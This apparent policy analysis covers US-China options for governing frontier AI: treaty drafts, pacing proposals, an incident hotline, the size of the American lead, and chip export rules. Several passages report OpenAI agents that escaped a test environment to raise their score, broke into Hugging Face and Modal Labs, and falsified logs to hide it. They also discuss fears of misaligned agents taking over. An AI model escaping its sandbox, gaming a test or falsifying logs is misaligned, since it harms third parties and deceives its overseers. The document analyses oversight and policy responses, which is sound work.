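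Altman presents international decision-making as a protection against domination. He told the Security Council in September 2026 that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak. China might gain even from an unequal body, because it would have some say over American laboratories that it can now only watch from outside. But that gain depends on the voting rule, and a country with one vote in a US-led body would have good reason to ask for a veto.

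The American government does not currently want such a body. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulator at the same Security Council meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international work to sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, but he risked little by doing so while Washington was certain to refuse.

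### The treaty against superintelligence

Drafts of a binding AI treaty go back to at least 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues' draft is far more detailed, particularly about who makes decisions.

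An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first two members. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission.

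To enforce these limits, the two governments would track the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) into declared data centres under permanent monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a slightly smaller cluster could do some unsupervised training but would struggle to produce a banned model.

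The draft would also ban research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP models using only 10²² FLOP, without needing approval.

Existing models could stay in use, with limits on further training. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 seemed unable to do much themselves to build superintelligence. They warned that a later treaty might need to control the use of models as well as their training. After Mythos and the break-ins by OpenAI agents, a treaty drafted now would probably need those controls on use.

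### Two equal votes

A two-member council that needs consensus can easily deadlock. Scher and colleagues write the main bans into the treaty itself so that they stay in force during a deadlock. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits on training and chip clusters, or the boundaries of banned research, without waiting for the council, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both members approved it.

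Deadlock would do more harm to inspections. Inspectors would have permanent access to declared data centres, but the more worrying violations would happen elsewhere. To visit a suspected secret site, inspectors would need the consent of the whole council, including the country under suspicion. China and the United States could therefore each veto any such visit on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

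Under the proposal, neither country would depend on the council for its information. Each would continue to use its own satellites and intelligence services, receive everything the technical body collects, and offer asylum to whistleblowers from the other. If one government used its veto, the other could treat that as a sign of guilt. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of detection, but it makes the authority less important. If each country mainly trusts its own intelligence, the authority's main contribution is access to the declared sites.

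The same voting rule would stop the council from declaring either member in breach. The draft therefore allows any country to take "Protective Actions" on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage AI systems through cyberattacks or destroy data centres by military force. The other parties would promise in advance not to treat such an action as aggression if it was necessary and proportionate.

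Either country seems unlikely to keep that promise after the other has bombed one of its data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves in any case, and that an explicit rule makes deterrence clearer. The threat may work against a small country outside the agreement, but between two nuclear powers it would be either not credible or extremely dangerous.

A country would be more likely to respond to a serious breach by leaving. It would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such terms are difficult to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft, installing switches that would let each government permanently shut down the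 other's chips. The switches would let either country punish a violation without using force, but both would also be strongly tempted to use them in a crisis over something else.

### Who would control the authority

Under the treaty, the United States and China would hold great power over people who had no say in it. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the two governments would decide on them. Each government would also have to keep in contact with researchers who work on subjects close to the banned ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and suggest that American and Chinese officials could interview such people and monitor where they work.

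They concede that governments could misuse these powers for authoritarian ends, but argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that without an agreement, a private company, perhaps together with government agencies, would build superintelligence, and between one and ten people would control it. They also expect narrow legal limits, transparency and multilateral control to reduce abuse.

The comparison favours the treaty if superintelligence is coming. Someone who doubts that would see the treaty as a sure loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a remote danger. Multilateral control might also do little to protect people from their own government's misuse of the system. If the Chinese government misused it, a Chinese researcher could expect little help from American inspectors, who would be there to look for banned training, and the same would be true for an American researcher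 and Chinese inspectors. The joint laboratory raises a similar concern, because every other country would depend on two governments for access to the best model.

Scher and colleagues do not claim that either government is ready to sign. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the present relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Some American politicians want much more. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. Supporters of an American ban would still have to consider what China was doing.

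The MIRI draft outlines a possible path in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders. The declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The governments would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before very large training runs. Binding limits and inspections would come later. The incident channel agreed in September resembles the proposed secure channels, but the two governments have not announced a promise on cyberattacks or a plan to give notice of training runs.

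## The case for coordination without a shared authority

Some supporters of cooperation would go no further than having Washington and Beijing warn each other about accidents, agree on the content of some rules and exchange safety research, while each keeps full control over AI at home. None of this needs inspectors or a council. It is also about as far as the American government will go. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

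### The pacing letter and Amodei's three steps

Many of these supporters also want AI development to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading American AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means deliberately slowing or timing frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the statement.

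In the text that thezvi reprinted, the employees warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing, and they don't describe those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a pause. People who want international inspectors and people who want only common safety tests could both sign this letter.

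In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good remedy. They are uncertain about the first two but favour preparing now, with measures that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

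Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more definite plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
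2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with due attention to verification.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he doesn't want to halt training.

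The plan brings China in last, on terms it dislikes. Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the incident channel but again paired coordination with "holding the line on export controls". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times had called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing could still gain from the first step, since outside evaluators might reveal problems that American laboratories would otherwise keep quiet about.

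The United States may be able to slow down somewhat without any agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies tested new models for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less new material to learn from. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, estimating that China would catch up within about six months of an American pause, but a pause is a stronger measure than a delay in release. Delaying release does not slow the growth of abilities inside the laboratory, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

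### Five proposals for the September talks

Shortly before the two governments met, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, published the most detailed agenda for them, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The governments have fully agreed to one of its five proposals.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in September as the incident channel; no opening date |
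| A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI | None published |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue on AI, with no announced group on pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None published |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control and pacing | None; each government issued its own list of results |

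The definition would probably be the hardest to agree on. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, called for a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition", and the think tank wants to start from that phrase. But the two governments would classify their main complaints differently. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Washington treats this as a security matter, while Beijing rejects the accusation and could just as easily call it competition. A definition limited to loss of control would avoid this dispute, but it would still be hard to say when a model is advanced enough to count. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

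The proposal on research is the only one that could work if China did nothing in return. Chinese developers could use published American methods to make their open-weight models safer, which would benefit everyone who uses those models. The Center for American Progress also argues that better control techniques give no lasting competitive advantage. This is doubtful, because training on human ratings began partly as safety research and later made chatbots such as ChatGPT much more useful. Still, researchers could publish some safety methods, such as those for detecting deception in a model, without giving a rival much help in building a more capable one.

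Before the talks, Reuters reported that American officials had floated the less ambitious idea of asking both countries' laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Companies see their own systems' failures first and could warn each other without waiting for diplomats. But a company that reports an accident risks investigations and lost customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the competitive pressure on any company that slows down alone. American laboratories would also have to share information with Chinese companies that the US government accuses of stealing from them. The Center for American Progress considers self-policing insufficient after the summer's break-ins, and prefers that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions.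 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that honestly showing what American laboratories have observed would be "a huge way to influence China".

### How an incident channel would work

Before one government can warn the other, a company has to notice that one of its systems has done something it shouldn't have, which can be difficult. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The company then has to tell its own government, which is why Triolo wants both countries to have domestic reporting duties first. If companies can choose whether and when to report, their government may have no warning to pass on.

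Officials next compare the report with a threshold. The American proposal in September covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), but neither government has published a more exact threshold. The thresholds analysts suggest could each involve a different level of government. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access to computers in the other country, might lead to a message between technical staff. Chan's test, serious physical or economic harm, might bring in senior officials. Under Sisson's proposal, both leaders would quickly hear of an incident that affected nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance. Her distinction between research accidents and deliberate attacks would help officials choose a response, although they may not know the cause when they have to send the first message.

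Bessent wants the United States and China each to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo suggests that the technical staff involved could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. For a warning to be useful, the staff would have to specify which computers the AI system had reached, whether it was still active and how to recognise its network traffic.

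The sender then shuts down the agents and keeps the records, while the receiver closes the security holes they used and looks for other victims. The receiver must also decide whether to believe the explanation. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes this as one of the channel's main purposes, because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack might retaliate, perhaps with automated systems of its own.

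### The Hugging Face attack with a Chinese victim

The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, from 11 to 13 July 2026. They were taking a cybersecurity test and, according to Axios, escaped from a locked environment to try to get a higher score. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Suppose the victim had been a similar platform in China and the channel had already been open.

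Even a strict American reporting law would have given Washington nothing to report during the attack, because OpenAI had not yet traced the break-in to its agents. Beijing could have sent a message only if the Chinese company had noticed the intruders and told the authorities within a day or two.

The channel Bessent describes is for warnings about a country's own models. Unless it also carried questions from the victim's side, it would have been of no use on 16 July, when it could have helped most. Beijing knew of a break-in that day and could have passed on technical traces and asked whether any American laboratory had lost control of its agents. American officials could then have asked the few companies capable of running so many agents to check their records, and OpenAI might have found the answer before 20 July. Without such a channel, Chinese investigators would have had four days to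 wonder who was behind a sophisticated attack, and American intelligence would have been an obvious suspect.

Washington could have sent a proper notification from 20 July, nine days after the attack began. The incident clearly met Triolo's threshold. It probably fell short of Chan's, since Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. It also did not touch the systems for which Sisson would involve the two leaders. An official judging by the damage would not call it a threat to national security, but one judging by what the agents had shown they could do might.

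OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so an official notice would have come at most about a day earlier. It could still have included technical details that OpenAI didn't want to publish. It might also have alerted other victims, because the agents had hacked at least one more company, Modal Labs.

Beijing might not have believed the notice, since a government caught spying could also blame a runaway AI. Independent evidence would have helped, but METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did not publish its investigation of the incident until 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack. Evaluators already working inside the company, as Amodei proposes, could probably have confirmed the basic facts sooner. Chinese officials would still have had to trust an American organisation, though they might have found that easier than trusting the American government.

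### Information without restraint

Even a channel that worked perfectly would not stop either country from racing. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Accident reports could not settle whether he is right, because they would show some of what had gone wrong in Chinese laboratories but not how fast those laboratories were working or what they planned to train next.

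Shared evidence might change how dangerous each government thinks racing is. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, frightening reports that raised a leader's estimate of the danger from 5% to 15% would make him willing to hold back, provided he thought the other country would do the same. Such evidence can therefore make both governments want restraint, but it can't give either one the confidence it would need that the other will hold back too.

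A report on how an agent escaped might also expose secrets, such as a weakness in the company's security, a flaw in widely used software or an ability the rival did not know the model had. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The first message could leave out the model's design and the method of escape, and include only what the receiver needs to defend its computers. Even that may reveal too much if the agents used a software flaw that an intelligence agency wanted to keep for itself.

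Supporters reply that governments need habits and definitions before they can make stronger arrangements. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, want regular contact to begin before a crisis. This seems right for the channel, since officials who have never exchanged a routine message will find it hard to judge an alarming one. Inspectors would also need an agreed definition of what they were looking for. But the same first steps can lead to very different outcomes. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes moving from voluntary pledges to binding rules and an international enforcement body, an outcome Kratsios does not want from the dialogue.

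George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that substantive cooperation would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest is enough. The disagreement matters because trust could take years to build, and Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in May, but their governments did not formally agree on it, or on the channel, until September. If Amodei is roughly right, the two governments need to start on verification while they are still building habits of cooperation. The Institute for Progress recommends working on guidelines and verification in the same dialogue, which fits that timetable better.

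## The case for keeping the American lead instead

The Trump administration's main answer to the dangers of AI is to stay ahead of China. Its AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. Until he spoke of joint guardrails in November, Trump insisted that regulation would help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress. He added that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

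### Why a lead might be safer

A developer that is well ahead can spend months testing a model, while one with a rival just behind it may feel it has to release at once. Amodei wants to slow down, but he wrote that democracies can do so only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). On this view, an authority that made the two countries equal would remove the lead that gives developers time to be cautious.

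A lead also gives the United States something to bargain with, such as the chips China wants. If it shared its best technology at the start, as the joint laboratory would require, it would have much less to offer later in return for Chinese restraint.

Inspection and shared research would probably help China more than the United States. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how the company connects its chips or organises a training run, and China has more to learn because it is behind. Even the Center for American Progress, which wants talks on slowing down, cites Beijing's record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property and would limit shared research to alignment and control.

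The two governments might also differ in how well they keep the same promise. Journalists, courts and Congress scrutinize American companies, so an American project would be hard to keep secret for long. A Chinese one might be easier to hide. If the United States held back and China only pretended to, China would gain the advantage.

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who thinks the September summit achieved about as much as relations allow, has a more political reason for his doubts. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits now. McGuire still sees some value in dialogue to help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

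### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The United States does have a lead, then, but estimates of its size vary by source and method. The table combines Epoch AI's figures with others reported by Caixin Global (2026), The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

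| Date | Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models with the frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | Stanford HAI | The top American and Chinese models | 2.7% in performance |
| May 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models | About 8 months |
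| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models from any country with closed ones | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Two Chinese models with closed frontier models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models with closed ones, by the length of task they can do | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Anthropic's model, on the LiveBench tests | 3% in score |
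| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figure of four months covers open-weight models from every country, so it doesn't measure the Chinese gap specifically. The British institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. But its estimate does not cover mathematics, ordinary programming or AI research. The percentages can't be compared directly with the gaps in months because they don't measure time. DeepSeek scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic 83.4, but when the best models have similar scores, a difference of two points can still take months to close.

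Even a single index can give several estimates of the gap, because the frontier advances in jumps as developers release new models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that an analyst can date the gap from the frontier model just above the follower, which makes it look too short, or from the one just below, which makes it look too long. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier, while GPT-5, which scored slightly less, had come out more than eight months earlier. An analyst can also convert the difference in scores into time. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model on the index was 6.1 points ahead. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances 14 points a year, so that lead equals about five months.

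Some of the organizations measuring the gap also have an interest in the result. CAISI, which reported in May that the gap was widening, is part of a government that wants to show its controls are working. The Decoder noted that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap. Mozilla, which promotes open models, found a small one.

The gap is much wider for some skills than for others. In July 2026 Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability. The same month, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3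 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), which quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap between the two countries "narrow and fragile". Late in the autumn, the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which may explain part of that difference. The gap could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware.

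Most of the estimates in months put China four to eight months behind the United States, so half a year is a reasonable summary of the gap in late 2026. These estimates all rest on models that outsiders can test. American companies have withheld some of their strongest systems, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for unreleased Chinese models.

### Chips and rented computing power

Washington protects the lead mainly by limiting the chips China can buy. It introduced controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has changed them several times. The most powerful chip Chinese companies can now buy is Nvidia's H200, and the seller needs an American licence. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow these sales. Bessent said in November 2026 that few Chinese companies had ordered H200s because China is trying to build its own chips, according to a Reuters report in The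 Straits Times. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Huawei's next AI chip should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with at least 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's newest chip.

Chinese companies have been able to get round the export controls by renting chips in data centres outside China, such as in Malaysia. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power over a network was not exporting, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Counts of the chips inside China may therefore understate the computing power Chinese companies can use.

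On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule against large-scale renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a company based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

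Running at full speed, 760 H100s would take about 50 days to do the calculations that went into DeepSeek-V3, though in practice they would need several months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a model of that size. But Grok 4, an American model released in July 2025, took almost 150 times as much computation, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Renting from several small sites would not avoid the limit if they shared the work, because the limit applies to the total across linked data centres.

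Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the rule took effect on 19 November as planned, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

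WilmerHale doubts that the department has the legal authority for all of this. The department backed a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, but the bill has not become law. A data centre that lost its Chinese customers could cite that history in court.

The rule may already be having an effect. Reuters, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But shortages also give Chinese companies a reason to make do with less. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. In a report that Mint summarised, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence attributed China's progress partly to researchers' skill at fitting models to the available hardware. Trump made a similar point about cutting off chip sales to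 China altogether, saying "they'll make them themselves".

### The distillation dispute

American officials say that Chinese developers also keep up by distilling American models. On the day of Bessent's "can't pause" remark, the FBI and two other agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process. The agencies said the companies might have acted with the Chinese government's knowledge. Bessent told Congress that distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Beijing rejects the accusation, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

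Distillation needs far less text than ordinary training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, but it used only about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning problems, to distil R1 into smaller models. Millions of answers from a better model could therefore pass on a good deal of skill, even though they amount to only billions of tokens.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks in the test than its general ranking would predict. Public American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a distiller would presumably find few good answers to copy. But Moonshot could also have put less work into that skill, and the test result is consistent with either explanation.

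American companies are making distillation harder by hiding the reasoning their models write before they answer. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly finding distillation harder. If these defences work, the American lead should grow without any agreement with China.

But Bessent's argument against a pause gets weaker the more Chinese progress depends on American models, because a pause would soon leave Chinese companies with no better models to copy. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. It separates what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and spying.

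Suppose China is seven months behind and American companies stop developing new models. If Chinese developers continue at their present speed, they catch up in seven months. If they advance at only half that speed without new American models to learn from, they catch up in 14. Nobody has measured how fast they would advance on their own, but even if they rely on American models now, they would not stop altogether.

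### Who would sign

The country in the lead has little reason to sign an agreement under which it would lose that lead. It could in principle wait until it was far enough ahead to slow down safely. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead that would be, none had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

Qian thinks much of the fear comes from Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite worries about Chinese researchers going home. If the United States bases its judgment of how large a lead is enough on such fears, it could stay ahead for years and never feel ready to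 slow down.

China, as the follower, has the opposite worry, that an agreement will freeze it in second place. If both countries stopped training at the same time, the United States would keep its lead. If they accepted the same ceiling on ability or training compute, China could keep working until it reached the ceiling, and the lead would disappear. Washington would therefore prefer a limit on the speed of progress, and Beijing would prefer an equal ceiling, even if both thought AI equally dangerous.

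A narrow gap could make an agreement easier because neither country would give up much. The United States would lose a lead of a few months that it might lose anyway, and China would accept near-equality. But a narrow gap also makes cheating more tempting, because a short secret project could put the cheater ahead. And it encourages China to think, as McGuire says, that it can catch up without an agreement.

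With a wide gap, the United States could slow down first without losing its lead, and it would have less need of China's consent. China would probably want something in return for staying behind, such as chips or access to American models. Washington has shown little interest in such a trade. The Commerce Department issued the November rule just as Trump set off to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. The pressure did not stop Xi from meeting him. But a restriction gives Washington bargaining power only if Washington is willing to lift it, and neither government has announced an offer to relax chip controls in return for limits on AI.

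### If the leader loses control

Bessent told Congress that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". That is a good reason to want a lead if whoever builds the technology can control it, but if nobody can, the leading country reaches the danger first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, an American company, and the break-in did not depend on Chinese laboratories catching up. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably regards an American company rushing out a new model as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI.

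A lead can reduce this danger only if the leader uses it to slow down. Amodei thinks one or two extra years would make a large difference. The United States is only about half a year ahead, so even using its whole lead would give it less than one extra year, unless China slowed down too or depended heavily on American models. And a government that tells its companies they can't pause is unlikely to use any of the lead to slow down.

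Shorter pauses are possible. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. They did so without waiting for China or losing the lead.

An American lead offers better protection against people who misuse Chinese models. In the July test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Stronger American models could find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But because Kimi K3 is open-weight, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and defenders have only until the next such model is released to make those repairs.

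## What Beijing says it wants

In its official documents, China asks for worldwide rules on AI, made through the United Nations or another broad body in which developing countries have a large say. It has not proposed an authority run by Beijing and Washington. Xi Jinping announced the first of these documents, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

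In the Initiative, China supports safety tests based on a system's level of risk and says that AI must always remain under human control. It also supports talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. But China also says there that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Chinese diplomats use that phrase for sanctions and export controls, and the United States had tightened its chip controls the day before China released the Initiative. China has addressed both human control and access to technology in the same documents ever since.

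Premier Li Qiang went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, when he proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025), a column in the state-run China Daily, reports his warning that AI could otherwise become exclusive to a few countries and companies. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same time, which Dzodin says provides for a UN-led body to coordinate AI development and regulation, along with shared technology and joint research. Dzodin, who admires the plan, compares the proposed organisation to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which runs experiments for its members but does not regulate research elsewhere.

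### WAICO

The organisation that China founded a year later is independent of the UN. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters, and Xi announced it the next day. Its founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The United States did not join. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

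Under its founding agreement, WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its members also promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and to work by "extensive consultation", according to Rediff's *Xi Jinping Calls For Global AI Collaboration, Not Solo Performance* (2026). Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no council, voting rule, inspectors or power to give orders to governments or companies. An organisation that works by consultation could presumably bind a member only with that member's consent.

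WAICO is a standing body, but from what China has announced, it offers dialogue and development aid, and its members make the final decisions. Giving it stronger powers would make little difference to frontier AI, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it. A WAICO rule on frontier models would apply mainly to Chinese laboratories, which Beijing can already regulate by itself.

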